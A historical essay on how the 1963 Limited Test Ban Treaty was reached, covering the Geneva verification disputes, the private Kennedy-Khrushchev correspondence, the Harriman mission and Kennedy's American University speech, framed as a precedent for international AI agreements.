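# The Harriman Mission of 1963 and Whether Leader-to-Leader Diplomacy Can Speed AI Agreements

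## The test ban talks before July 1963

The limited test ban is a 1963 treaty in which the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) calls it the first major formal arms control agreement between the two sides in the Cold War. Negotiators initialled the text in Moscow on 25 July 1963, ten days after their first meeting there. The three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August, the US Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October. The Moscow talks came at the end of a long and mostly unsuccessful negotiation that had begun in Geneva on 31 October 1958.

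Six men matter most in what follows. John F. Kennedy was president of the United States from January 1961. Nikita Khrushchev headed the Soviet government as chairman of its Council of Ministers. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, joined Kennedy in several test ban offers to Moscow. Averell Harriman, Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs, led the American delegation in July 1963, and Lord Hailsham, Britain's Minister of Science, led the British one. Khrushchev presided on the first day of the talks, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, took over on 16 July, according to the communiqué in the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963).

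### Why governments wanted to stop testing

Public alarm about nuclear testing began with fallout, the radioactive debris from an explosion. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1953. In March 1954 the Americans tested a device at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. They expected it to yield eight megatons, but it yielded about 15 and spread dangerous fallout over a far larger area than they had estimated. Debris fell on the inhabitants of a nearby atoll and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose crew developed radiation sickness. The official history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* traces the worldwide pressure for a ban to these accidents and to the fear of genetic damage that followed.

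A second motive was to slow the arms race. Weapon designers learn from tests, so a halt would delay the development of new warheads. It would also tend to preserve whatever lead a country already had. In 1958, when the United States was ahead, the physicist Hans Bethe used this as an argument for negotiating, warning that more testing by both sides would only shrink the American lead.

The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries was also a concern. France exploded its first device in February 1960, China was working towards one, and Moscow worried about West Germany. Kennedy had supported a ban since 1956 because he believed it would keep other countries from acquiring the bomb, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for technical information.

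These motives do not all call for the same treaty. A limited ban deals with fallout, which comes overwhelmingly from explosions in the open. A government that wants to stop the development of warheads needs a comprehensive ban, which also covers underground tests, because designers can move most of their work below ground. Some people in Washington wanted a limited ban but not a comprehensive one. Henry Kissinger, then a professor, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October 1958 that the United States should end the tests that produced appreciable fallout, but should accept a complete ban only as part of a general disarmament agreement that included conventional forces. The Geneva negotiators nevertheless set out to write a comprehensive ban, which raised a problem in seismology.

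### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

The Soviet Union first proposed an end to testing in May 1955, as part of a much larger disarmament plan. In October 1956, Premier Nikolai Bulganin, Khrushchev's predecessor, wrote to President Eisenhower that other countries would detect any atomic or hydrogen explosion, so a ban needed no international control. Eisenhower answered that this was probably true of very large weapons but unproven for smaller ones, given the size of Soviet territory.

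In July and August 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out which nuclear tests could be detected. They had the most trouble telling underground explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first movement at any seismograph should be a push. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slip past each other, so some stations record a push first and others a pull. The Western scientists regarded this "first motion" as the only proven way to tell the two apart. But the first push from an explosion is faint, and if noise at a station hides it, the downward swing that follows can be mistaken for the first motion of an earthquake. The scientists also had to base all their estimates for underground tests on one American explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier shot of September 1957.

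The number of monitoring stations, or control posts, that a ban needed depended on the smallest explosion it had to detect. The Soviet scientists proposed 100 to 110 posts. By Western estimates, that network would identify 90 percent of underground explosions of 20 kilotons, but only 50 percent of those of five kilotons and 5 percent of those of one kiloton. Two American physicists calculated that a 90 percent chance of detecting a one-kiloton test would require about 650 posts. The conference settled on 170 to 180, a figure that stayed fixed for the next three years. The experts also agreed that even this network could not distinguish 20 to 100 earthquakes a year, each about as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, from bombs by signal alone. To resolve those cases, an international team would have to travel to the site and look for evidence of a test, which the negotiators called on-site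 inspection.

Once they had the report, the three nuclear powers opened their Conference on the Discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon Tests. All three also stopped testing, the Soviet Union a few days late, in a voluntary moratorium that lasted almost three years. The delegates needed a three-hour private meeting to agree on the conference's title, and even then the Americans took "discontinuance" to mean a suspension while the Soviet side took it to mean a permanent end. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop* reported at the opening that Semyon Tsarapkin, the chief Soviet delegate, wanted all tests to stop immediately and permanently, with inspection left for later. The Western governments would not accept a ban before settling how to police it.

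New seismic data then undermined the technical basis for the talks. In the autumn of 1958, just before the moratorium, the United States had fired more underground tests, two of which gave usable seismic records. From these, American scientists lowered their estimate of Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Because earthquakes become much more numerous as magnitude falls, even this small revision meant that an explosion of a given size had to be distinguished from far more natural tremors. The scientists also concluded that the first motion had to be three times as strong as the background noise, rather than twice as strong, as the experts had assumed. On 5 January 1959 the American delegation told the conference that the number of unidentifiable earthquakes would be at least ten times the earlier estimate, or 200 to 1,000 a year. Later that month Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist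 who had led the evaluation, gave a Senate subcommittee a range of 700 to 3,000.

Tsarapkin's delegation at first refused even to convene a technical group on the new data. This was understandable, because the Soviet side had accepted a negotiated compromise in August, and by January the Americans were saying that it required many more stations, many more inspections, or a treaty that exempted small underground tests. Still, the Americans had a real problem, and they soon had another. The physicist Albert Latter calculated that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, although Bethe had presented a paper at the experts' conference purporting to show that such muffling would not work. By 1962 Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, was telling senators that a state using the method could hide explosions of well over ten kilotons.

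In 1960 the United States tried to avoid the problem by proposing a phased treaty that would at first exclude underground events below magnitude 4.75, but the two sides still disagreed about inspecting larger ones. The Soviet government suspected that inspectors would be spies, and OSTI adds that it feared they might discover the country had far fewer deliverable weapons than it claimed. Soviet negotiators therefore wanted a veto over the control system's operations and a low, fixed limit on the number of visits. The Americans replied that inspections would be meaningless if the country under suspicion could block them, and that the number of visits should depend on the number of suspicious tremors. In March 1961 the Soviet side went further and asked for the control organisation to be run by a three-member council, including one Communist member, whose decisions would have to be unanimous.

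It is uncertain whether the two sides could have closed this gap. Jacobson and Stein, who interviewed many of the American participants, doubt that Moscow would ever have accepted a treaty with on-site inspection, but they also fault Washington for never making an offer generous enough to test this. They report that some American officials who disliked the idea of a ban favoured an elaborate control organisation as a convenient way to work against one.

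### The collapse of the conference and the limited alternative

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and carried out about fifty explosions in three months, including the largest ever, at 58 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the following April. The talks continued for a while anyway. At the 341st session, according to Time's *Foreign Relations Ho Hum*, Tsarapkin offered a four-paragraph treaty that would ban all tests immediately, without inspection. The conference broke up on 29 January 1962, and in March a new Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, also in Geneva, took up the subject.

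An American research programme called Vela found that earlier estimates of the number of unidentifiable tremors in the Soviet Union had been about two and a half times too high, and the American delegation lowered its figure to 50 to 75 a year. By 1963 American officials thought they could detect underground explosions from stations outside the Soviet Union about as well as they had once expected to from stations inside it. But they could not always tell whether a tremor was an explosion or an earthquake, and Washington still wanted inspections. In early 1963 the two governments were deadlocked, with the United States asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offering three.

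A limited ban avoided these problems by leaving out underground tests, which had caused them. Debris from an explosion in the open air drifts across borders, where other countries can collect it, so a government can watch for cheating from its own territory. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on tests in the lower atmosphere in April 1959, as the first stage of a comprehensive treaty and with some international controls. In September 1961 Kennedy and Macmillan offered an atmospheric ban with no international controls, and on 27 August 1962 their delegates in Geneva proposed a draft treaty covering tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Moscow rejected both of the later offers. Khrushchev accepted the three-environment ban only in a speech on 2 July 1963, two weeks before Harriman and Hailsham met him.

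The usual explanation, also given by the U.S. Department of State, is that both sides considered their existing equipment adequate for those environments. American testimony from 1962, cited by Jacobson and Stein, casts doubt on this. Nitze told senators that the United States had only a "very limited and unevaluated capability" to detect explosions in outer space, and the first satellites for the purpose were not due until the autumn of 1963. Another official said the government had decided against an underwater listening system because Soviet tests at sea seemed unlikely and the equipment was expensive. There was no way to prove that a test had taken place in a Soviet lake. The limited ban was thus verifiable where it mattered most, and elsewhere the Americans accepted a risk that they refused to accept underground.

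The treaty is short. It bans weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the three environments. The second phrase covers blasts for canals or mining, because an observer would have trouble telling them from weapon tests. Underground explosions remain legal unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state that conducts them. There are no inspectors and no control organisation. The treaty has no end date, but a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. In the preamble, the governments commit to keep seeking an end to all tests. France and China never signed.

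### Four ways to count the time

How quickly the treaty came depends on the starting point. Four are in use, all ending with the initialling on 25 July 1963.

| Starting point | Date | Time to the initialling |
|---|---|---|
| First Moscow meeting | 15 July 1963 | 10 days |
| Kennedy's speech at American University | 10 June 1963 | 45 days |
| Joint letter from Kennedy and Macmillan to Khrushchev | 15 April 1963 | 101 days |
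| Opening of the Geneva conference | 31 October 1958 | nearly 5 years |

The ten days of talks show how fast a small delegation can finish a text once governments agree on what kind of treaty they want. The envoys did not solve the inspection dispute. According to Harriman's report of the first meeting, quoted in the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections, and Harriman and Hailsham said that their governments would accept a ban in three environments without any. This settled the largest question on the first day, and the remaining bargaining was about a narrower treaty.

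The argument for crediting Kennedy's speech depends on the 45 days between the speech and the initialing of the treaty. However, Kennedy used the speech to announce that the three governments had already agreed to meet in Moscow, so it may have improved the meeting's chances of success but cannot have brought the meeting about.

The 101-day count is the fairest of the four for testing the argument that contacts between leaders speed up agreements. In the letter, printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and Macmillan offered to send Khrushchev "very senior representatives who would be empowered to speak for us". The count therefore runs from the proposal of the Moscow mission to its result and includes the weeks of waiting that the ten-day figure leaves out. Khrushchev received the letter only on 24 April, so for him the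 period was 92 days. Even the 101-day count makes the leaders look somewhat faster than they were, since the letter refers to an exchange between them on the same subject in February and March 1962.

Any claim about how long rival governments take to agree on limits for a dangerous technology, including the claim that 1963 is a precedent for doing it quickly, should count the nearly five years of talks before Harriman's mission. Officials spent much of that time learning what they could detect and which demands the other side would never meet, and Harriman's delegation did not have to repeat the work. One could also add the three years between the first Soviet proposal in 1955 and the start of those talks. The resulting treaty was also more limited than the one the Geneva delegates had met to write. Diplomats did not complete a comprehensive test ban until 1996 (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited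 Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*), and in the meantime the nuclear powers kept testing underground for three decades.

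## The private letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev

The joint letter of April 1963 came about a year and a half into a private correspondence between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Khrushchev began it at the end of September 1961, less than four months after the two men met in Vienna. He wanted them to write in a "purely informal and personal way", as quoted in the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's. Georgi Bolshakov brought the first letter to New York and gave it to Pierre Salinger, Kennedy's press secretary. Bolshakov edited the magazine *USSR* and was a counselor at the Soviet embassy, according to the list of names in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume VI, Kennedy-Khrushchev Exchanges*. He also worked for Soviet military intelligence. Kennedy agreed to the exchange in October and promised that only Dean Rusk, his Secretary of State, and a few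 close associates would know of it. The State Department's *List of Sources* calls the file the "so-called Pen Pal correspondence".

The two leaders also kept sending each other formal letters through their embassies, and they published some of these letters. They discussed the test ban in both the private and the formal letters. Within four days in April 1963, Kennedy sent a private letter to clear up a quarrel and a formal letter, signed with Macmillan, to make an offer.

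### Who carried, drafted and read the letters

By 1963 two diplomats in Washington handled most of the private correspondence. They were Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, and Llewellyn Thompson, who advised Rusk on Soviet affairs. Thompson had spent five years as ambassador in Moscow, where Khrushchev came to regard him as always straightforward, according to the National Security Archive's *Tommy Thompson Kremlinologist* (2018). Thompson handed Kennedy's letters to Dobrynin, who forwarded them to Moscow and later brought back the answers.

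Meetings between Thompson and Dobrynin also let each side try out an idea before a leader proposed it in writing. On 6 April 1963 Thompson asked Dobrynin about sending a personal representative of the president to Moscow. Dobrynin immediately called it a very good idea and pressed him for names, so Thompson mentioned Rusk, Robert Kennedy and Harriman. Five days later Kennedy made the same proposal in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. When Dobrynin delivered Khrushchev's acceptance, he let Thompson know that Moscow would prefer Rusk.

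The letters were less personal than they looked, since on the American side officials wrote drafts and commented on each other's. Thompson sent copies of the April message to Rusk, to Rusk's deputy George Ball and to McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. An official named James Goodby drafted the joint letter that followed, and Bundy and William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, were among those who cleared it. Bundy rewrote its most delicate paragraph, and the White House consulted Kennedy on the final wording while he was in Palm Beach. Perhaps ten people saw such a letter before it went out, which was very few for an arms control negotiation, in which the Pentagon, the Atomic Energy Commission and the intelligence agencies would all expect to comment.

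Less is known about the drafting in Moscow, but there is one clue in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Conversation*. In it, Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, describes a paper that Dobrynin had given him about the inspection dispute and Cuba. Dobrynin said it was "from me", but Robert Kennedy understood that it came from "them", and it was full of "those funny phrases that Khrushchev uses". The Americans in the room were unsure whether it came from Khrushchev, the Soviet leadership as a group or an ambassador speaking for himself. Informal channels tend to create this kind of doubt because nobody has to sign the messages.

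Answers on matters of substance usually took between nine days and three weeks, as the main letters on the test ban show.

| Date | From | Main point on the test ban | Time to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September 1962 | Khrushchev | Discusses an American target of 1 January 1963 for an agreement | 10 days |
| 19 December 1962 | Khrushchev | Offers two or three inspections a year | 9 days |
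| 28 December 1962 | Kennedy | Denies that his negotiator ever named so low a figure | 10 days |
| 11 April 1963 | Kennedy | Suggests an "honest misunderstanding" and offers to send a personal representative | 19 days |
| 15 April 1963 | Kennedy and Macmillan | Offer to send senior representatives to negotiate in Moscow | 23 days |
| 30 May 1963 | Kennedy and Macmillan | Take up Khrushchev's agreement to receive them | 9 days |

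The longer delays between letters were mostly time spent deciding rather than time in transmission. In mid-May 1963, when the only question was the date of a visit, Khrushchev answered within two days. The joint letter is a partial exception, because nine of the 23 days between the letter and his reply passed before he received it. Washington had told the American and British ambassadors, Foy Kohler and Sir Humphrey Trevelyan, to deliver it to him personally within three days. When they asked Gromyko for an appointment on 17 April, he did not say where Khrushchev would be.

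In their private letters, the leaders could discuss several subjects together and speak more freely about their own side than their delegates in Geneva could. Kennedy's message of 11 April covered the test ban, Cuba, Laos and the American plan for a joint NATO nuclear force, which Moscow feared would put nuclear weapons in West German hands. He assured Khrushchev that the force could never be used without American consent. Kennedy also wrote that both of them were under great pressure from people with "a less patient and peaceful outlook", and he conceded that Soviet representatives might have reported in good faith something that his own representatives denied. A delegate at Geneva could hardly have said this on the record without seeming to doubt his own colleagues.

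### Two versions of one conversation

The quarrel Kennedy was trying to settle went back to the previous autumn. In October 1962, answering Khrushchev's September letter, Kennedy wrote that they were "within striking distance" of a three-environment ban, the treaty the three governments would eventually sign. He suggested finishing it by the new year while work on underground tests continued. The Soviet government did not take this up. The Cuban missile crisis began a week after Kennedy's letter, and at its end, on 28 October, he named the test ban as one of the subjects on which the two governments should now try to make progress.

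Khrushchev returned to the subject on 19 December, this time with a comprehensive ban in mind. With the Cuban crisis over, he wrote, they could solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. He offered two or three on-site inspections a year and three automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory, sealed instruments that both sides called "black boxes". This was a real change, since the Soviet government had insisted for the previous year that a ban needed no inspection. Khrushchev thought the offer would be enough because he understood that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator at Geneva, had told Soviet deputy foreign minister Vasily Kuznetsov that the United States could accept between two and four inspections.

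Nine days later, in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that Dean remembered the conversation differently. Dean said the only number of inspections he had mentioned was between eight and ten. Washington saw this as a large concession, because it had earlier demanded 12 to 20, and Kennedy had hoped Moscow would make a matching move. Instead, Khrushchev was again offering the two or three inspections that the Soviet government had earlier indicated it might allow.

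Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, is usually named as a second source of the Soviet belief, besides Dean's talk with Kuznetsov. He is said to have suggested to a Soviet scientist, Yevgeny Fedorov, that if Moscow offered a few inspections, the two governments could bargain their way to a number in between. If so, Fedorov may have reported an opening bid as a settlement. Informal contacts also caused confusion about the black boxes. Scientists from both countries had discussed them in September 1962 at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial meetings on nuclear dangers. Khrushchev thought the idea was a British proposal that Washington had accepted. Kennedy answered that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal, and that the Americans who signed the statement were private individuals, none of them a seismologist.

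These contacts were all prone to misreporting. Delegates and scientists talk informally so that they can explore a compromise without committing anyone, so they agree no joint record. But the listener still reports home, and he has an incentive to present good news as firm. Macmillan told Kennedy in March that "there is something queer" about Khrushchev's move towards inspection, and he wondered whether the Russians who passed on what they had picked up in Geneva had misunderstood or misrepresented it. The American side could also send mixed signals. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

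Even after the correction, Khrushchev held to two or three inspections, though on 7 January he agreed to move two of the seismic stations, as Kennedy had asked. He explained that the number could not be a starting point for bargaining because he considered inspection unnecessary and had agreed to it solely to remove the remaining differences. The Americans still tied the number of inspections to the number of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev saw inspections as a political concession in return for a treaty, and he thought he had been told how many would be enough.

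The letters led to a round of private talks. Foster met Tsarapkin and Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, ten times between 14 and 31 January, in New York and Washington. Macmillan learned of the plan only shortly beforehand and asked for a British seat, which the Soviet side accepted after the fourth meeting. The talks produced some useful information, including a list from Fedorenko of 73 permanent seismic stations in the Soviet Union and data from both sides on background noise at possible sites for the black boxes. But by 18 January Gromyko was complaining about the American approach, and on the 31st Fedorenko ended the talks and sent the subject back to the Eighteen-Nation Committee. An American briefing note, quoted by the U.S. Department of State, described this as a tactic to put pressure on Washington through other countries.

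The dispute also became public. On 20 January, in the middle of the talks, Washington released Kennedy's letter of 28 December, which showed the figure each leader attributed to Dean. The State Department's *March 1963* lists a statement that Foster made in Geneva on 1 March about the Dean and Kuznetsov conversations. By then the United States had lowered its figure to seven. After this publicity, a Soviet move from three to five, or an American one from seven to four, would have looked like admitting that the other side's version was right.

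Nearly four months passed between Khrushchev's offer and the joint letter of 15 April, and the misunderstanding accounts for a good part of that time, but not all of it. The two governments also disagreed about what to settle first. Moscow wanted to fix the quota and expected the details to follow easily, while Washington would not name a final number until it knew how inspectors would travel, what area they could search and whether they could visit regions without natural earthquakes. Agreeing on a number would have left those questions open. Without the misunderstanding, Moscow might not have made an offer at all. If Khrushchev accepted inspection only because he thought three visits would secure a treaty, then Dean's remarks, or the reports of them, produced a concession that the formal talks had not, but later undermined it.

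### Macmillan's pressure on Kennedy

Macmillan did more than anyone else to keep the exchange alive in the spring of 1963. He had been pressing for personal appeals to Khrushchev for over a year. In March 1962, with a new series of American atmospheric tests about 30 days away, he wrote to Kennedy that they must do "something more", both for their consciences and for world opinion. The two governments issued a joint statement on 9 April 1962, and Macmillan followed it with his own message to Khrushchev, promising to take part personally if the talks neared success or failure.

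On 16 March 1963 Macmillan told Kennedy that he now felt bound by that promise. Most of his 13-page letter was a history of the negotiations. At the end, in a passage printed by the U.S. Department of State, he listed ways to restart them. The West could offer five inspections at Geneva, but a refusal would hurt Kennedy politically. The three leaders could meet and try to settle the number. Or Kennedy could send Khrushchev a personal message, or an emissary "such as Averell or even your brother Bobby", to clear up the misunderstanding and find out whether Moscow would settle at about five. Macmillan also liked the idea of "bisques", a term from croquet and golf for a free turn or stroke that a player may take when he chooses. Under a test ban, a country could save up unused inspections and use them in a year with more suspicious tremors.

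Kennedy replied doubtfully in *Message From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, arguing that Khrushchev had too many other problems to give the test ban proper attention. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China and had to tell Soviet citizens that military spending would keep their living standards down. Kennedy thought a sudden new offer on numbers might only provoke a refusal. He also did not want a summit about the quota, because he might agree to a figure before he knew whether the rest of the verification system was acceptable. But he liked the idea of spreading the quota over several years, and he enclosed a draft joint letter.

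Kennedy and Macmillan then spent about two weeks on its wording. They disagreed mainly about a summit. Macmillan thought leaders should meet if their officials had reached a clearly defined deadlock. Kennedy would attend only if officials had come so close to agreement that success was very likely. In *Telegram From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, sent in mid-April, he reminded Macmillan that the Paris meeting of May 1960 had collapsed over an American spy plane shot down inside the Soviet Union. Kennedy saw no sign that Khrushchev made larger concessions in person, and wrote that the Soviet leader was "quite capable of making policy decisions at the end of a telegraph wire".

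This disagreement appeared in a single paragraph of the letter. Macmillan's redraft of 13 April, attached to *Note from Smith*, proposed a meeting of the three leaders first, then mentioned envoys as one way of preparing for it. Bundy told Rusk that this had "a little more summitry" than before, and he reversed the order. The final text proposed envoys first and left a summit as a possibility for later, if the envoys had nearly finished their work. Macmillan gave way on 15 April. The Moscow mission was therefore a compromise between a prime minister who wanted a summit and a president who did not. The two allies took a month to get from Macmillan's proposal to a letter they could both sign, which was longer than Khrushchev took to answer it.

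The letter contained a good argument for changing the method. As long as delegates bargained in the usual way, Kennedy and Macmillan wrote, each side would hesitate to change its position, because it "would appear to be surrendering some point of substance" with no treaty in return. Envoys empowered to speak for their leaders could negotiate the number of inspections and the procedures for them together, and each side could make its concessions conditional on the whole agreement. Kennedy and Macmillan were open to holding the talks either in Geneva between the existing delegates or in Moscow with Khrushchev himself.

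### Norman Cousins at the Black Sea

While the ambassadors' letter was still in draft, a private citizen, Norman Cousins, reached Khrushchev without difficulty. Cousins edited the *Saturday Review*, an American weekly, and campaigned against nuclear testing. He had met Khrushchev in December 1962 as an intermediary for the Vatican. Before his second visit, Kennedy asked him to tell Khrushchev that there had been an honest misunderstanding over inspections. They met at Khrushchev's Black Sea retreat on 12 April, the day after Thompson gave Dobrynin the private message containing the same phrase.

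Cousins later wrote that Khrushchev gave a domestic political reason for his anger. Khrushchev said he had persuaded the Council of Ministers to accept inspections by telling them that three would secure a treaty. Then the Americans had asked for eight, and he had looked foolish in front of his colleagues. He would not go back to them with a higher number. This account comes from Cousins alone, and Khrushchev had an obvious interest in presenting himself as unable to go further. Still, it fits what he had written on 7 January about the purpose of his offer, and he never raised that offer. If the account is true, the misunderstanding did so much harm partly because Khrushchev had lost some of his authority at home by relying on a mistaken report, and another letter assuring him of American good faith could not restore it.

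Macmillan had suggested an emissary in March, and the joint letter left Washington a week before Cousins reported to Kennedy on 22 April, so Cousins should not be credited with the Moscow mission. He did give Kennedy a fuller picture of Khrushchev's difficulties than the official exchanges had. He also urged the president to make a fresh public approach to the Soviet Union, advice that bore on the speech of 10 June.

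### From the first reply to the June acceptance

Khrushchev's first response to the joint letter was discouraging, according to informed Washington sources cited in NZPA-Reuter's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. Kennedy told reporters on the day the letter was delivered that he was not "overly sanguine" about an agreement. On 30 April Khrushchev answered the private message of 11 April. He left the test ban for a separate reply and wrote mainly about nuclear weapons in NATO countries, Cuba and Laos, but he accepted Kennedy's offer of a personal representative and suggested 10 to 12 June.

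This produced two planned visits to Moscow. The first, by Rusk, was arranged privately through Thompson and Dobrynin as an informal exchange of views, with no negotiation and as little publicity as possible. Kennedy replied on 13 May that the June dates were very inconvenient for him, and after further letters the two sides settled on 28 July. The second was the test ban mission offered in the joint letter. On that mission, Harriman and Hailsham had already initialled a treaty by the date fixed for Rusk's arrival. Sending an envoy was already familiar by then. Harriman had gone to Moscow in late April with a message on Laos, which is reproduced in HistoryCentral's *The Kennedy–Khrushchev Letters* (1963).

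Khrushchev replied on the test ban on 8 May. He devoted most of his letter to verification and returned to the old Soviet position that each country's own instruments could detect every test. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Soviet Ambassador* records Rusk's discussion of this point with Dobrynin. Rusk acknowledged that Soviet scientists might have better instruments, or that the United States might be easier to monitor, but he held to the American demand for inspections. He cited Washington's standing offer of an atmospheric ban without inspections as proof that it would change its policy when the science allowed. The two sides were further apart on the substance in May than they had been in January, but Khrushchev agreed, without enthusiasm, to receive the Western representatives.

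In a second joint letter, dated 30 May, Kennedy and Macmillan welcomed Khrushchev's willingness to see their envoys and proposed to send them that summer. Khrushchev accepted on 8 June, again after several pages of argument against inspection, and the governments settled on the middle of July. Kennedy made the plan public on 10 June. *Almost A Nuclear Summit* (1963), an editorial in New Zealand's The Press, called Khrushchev's endorsement "surprising". According to Hansard (1963), Macmillan told the House of Commons on 18 June only that the correspondence had led to an agreement to send special representatives "to discuss further the possibility of a test ban treaty".

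### The hotline

Two days after Macmillan spoke, American and Soviet delegates in Geneva signed a memorandum setting up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. This "hotline" had a different purpose from the private letters: it was meant to speed up communication in an emergency. During the missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken many hours to encode, send, decode and translate, and Khrushchev had resorted to announcing his decisions over Moscow radio. The new link used a pair of teleprinters instead of a telephone because both governments preferred written text to a hurried conversation through interpreters.

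The hotline opened on 30 August 1963, more than three weeks after the foreign ministers had signed the test ban treaty, so it played no part in the negotiations. Its first important use was in the Middle East war of 1967. The hotline did not come out of the leaders' correspondence either. Tsarapkin, who had spent years at Geneva failing to agree on inspections, signed the hotline memorandum for the Soviet Union about eleven weeks after his government had accepted the idea. Ordinary delegates could work quickly when neither side had to give anything up. A faster line would have saved only a few days of the several months spent on the test ban, because most of that time went on disputes that the leaders already understood.

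### An agreement to receive envoys

Kennedy and Khrushchev used their letters to "haggle over the details of an arms control agreement", as the synopsis at Blackwell's puts it. They argued over inspections, black boxes and the exact words of a conversation between two of their subordinates, but settled none of it. When Kennedy announced the Moscow talks on 10 June, he still described their aim as a comprehensive treaty. The inspection quota that had filled the letters since December was not in the final text. The governments instead signed a three-environment ban, which Khrushchev had read about in Kennedy's letter of October 1962, nine months before he agreed to it.

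On 8 June, Khrushchev agreed in writing to receive representatives with authority to speak for Kennedy and Macmillan. Getting this agreement took two joint letters, a private message, a visit from a magazine editor and a month of argument between London and Washington. When the envoys left for Moscow, they had an appointment with Khrushchev but no agreed terms.

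## The American University speech as a signal

Kennedy gave the speech on Monday 10 June 1963, two days after Khrushchev had agreed in writing to receive the envoys. He announced the Moscow talks and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Retrospectives often give the speech much of the credit for the treaty. PBS NewsHour's *Cold War Turning Point* (2013), for example, describes it as having "paved the way" for the ban. Since the talks were already arranged, the speech could speed them up mainly by changing what Khrushchev believed about Kennedy's intentions. Khrushchev had reason to be sceptical, because a president can praise peace without giving up much.

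### A draft that few officials saw

Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's chief speechwriter, wrote the speech with a small group of advisers. Carl Kaysen, Bundy's deputy, recalled helping him in GBH's *Interview with Carl Kaysen* (1986). Norman Cousins, who had urged Kennedy in April to make a fresh public approach to Moscow, sent a 16-page draft on 1 June. JFK Facts' *On This Day* cites the historian Peter Kuznick as saying that some of its language went into the speech. The work took weeks and was done in "relative secrecy", according to the Wilson Center's *President Kennedy's Momentous Two Days of Peace and Freedom in June, 1963*.

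Rusk and Kaysen discussed the draft by telephone on 9 June, according to a list of documents in the Office of the Historian's *June 1963*. If Rusk had not seen it before then, the State Department had less than a day to object. Kennedy, who was returning from a mayors' conference in Hawaii, picked up Sorensen in San Francisco, and they made the final edits on the flight to Washington. They landed at 9.15 on the morning of the speech, about an hour before it began, according to Truthdig's *What It Was Like to Be John F Kennedy*.

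The Pentagon also seems to have had little warning. Ten weeks after the speech, an officer who signed himself W.Y.S. wrote in a top secret paper that few people in the government had known beforehand about either the decision to negotiate in Moscow or the promise on testing. The paper, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, comes from the files of General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

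Kennedy had good reason to show the draft to few people. The Joint Chiefs, who head the armed services, objected to a comprehensive ban, and a Senate committee under John Stennis had supported them. Anyone in the Pentagon who saw the draft could have leaked it or tried to weaken its promise. The secrecy also limited what Moscow could learn from the speech. The speech showed what Kennedy wanted, but many of the officials who would have to defend a treaty before the Senate had not agreed to any of it.

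### What Kennedy said

Most of Kennedy's *American University Commencement* (1963) asks Americans to re-examine their attitudes toward peace, the Cold War and the Soviet Union. He recalled that at least 20 million Soviet citizens had died in the Second World War, and he said that no social system was so evil that its people lacked virtue. He argued that both alliances had a deep interest in halting the arms race. He still criticised communism and blamed the Soviet Union's drive to impose its system on others for most of the world's tension. The Ghanaian Times praised the speech warmly but said this line would cause "many to giggle".

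Near the end of the speech, Kennedy declared that the United States did not propose to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He said this was no substitute for a binding treaty, but he hoped it would help achieve one.

Kennedy's promise had no immediate practical effect. The United States had not tested in the atmosphere since November 1962. The promise still allowed underground tests and preparations for atmospheric ones, and those preparations continued. On 18 June, eight days after the speech, officials met to settle test preparations, including atmospheric tests overseas and improvements at Johnston Island, the Pacific base for the 1962 series. Taken literally, "other states" also included France, so a French atmospheric test would have released the United States from the promise.

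### How Moscow responded

Izvestia, the Soviet government newspaper, printed the speech in full. Edward Murrow reported this to Kennedy in his *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency* (1963), which reached the White House on the morning of 14 June. Soviet readers therefore saw the criticism of their government along with the compliments. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Interview with Norman Cousins* (1986), Cousins remembered that the Soviet authorities held the speech back for three days, then broadcast it, repeated it and printed it.

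Cousins thought Khrushchev had spent those three days weighing Kennedy's offer against a conciliatory letter from China, but this is doubtful. Cousins admitted he had no direct information about Khrushchev's reaction, and the best-known Chinese letter of that month, dated 14 June, was a long attack on Soviet policy. It may just have taken three days to translate a long speech and get permission to publish it.

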